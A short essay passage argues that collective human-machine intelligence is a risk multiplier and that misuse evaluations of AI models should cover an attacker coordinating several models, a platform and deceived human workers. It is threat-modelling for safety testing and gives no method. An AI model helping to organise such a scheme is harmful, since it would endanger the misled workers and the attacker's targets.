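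Collective human-machine intelligence is better treated as something that makes other risks worse, as London's crowded wooden houses made fires worse, than as a separate class of risk. Estimates of those other risks should take it into account. A company that tests whether its model could help an attacker usually tests the model alone or with one user. It may be more relevant to test what the attacker could do with several models, a work platform and fifty people who think they are working for a legitimate business.
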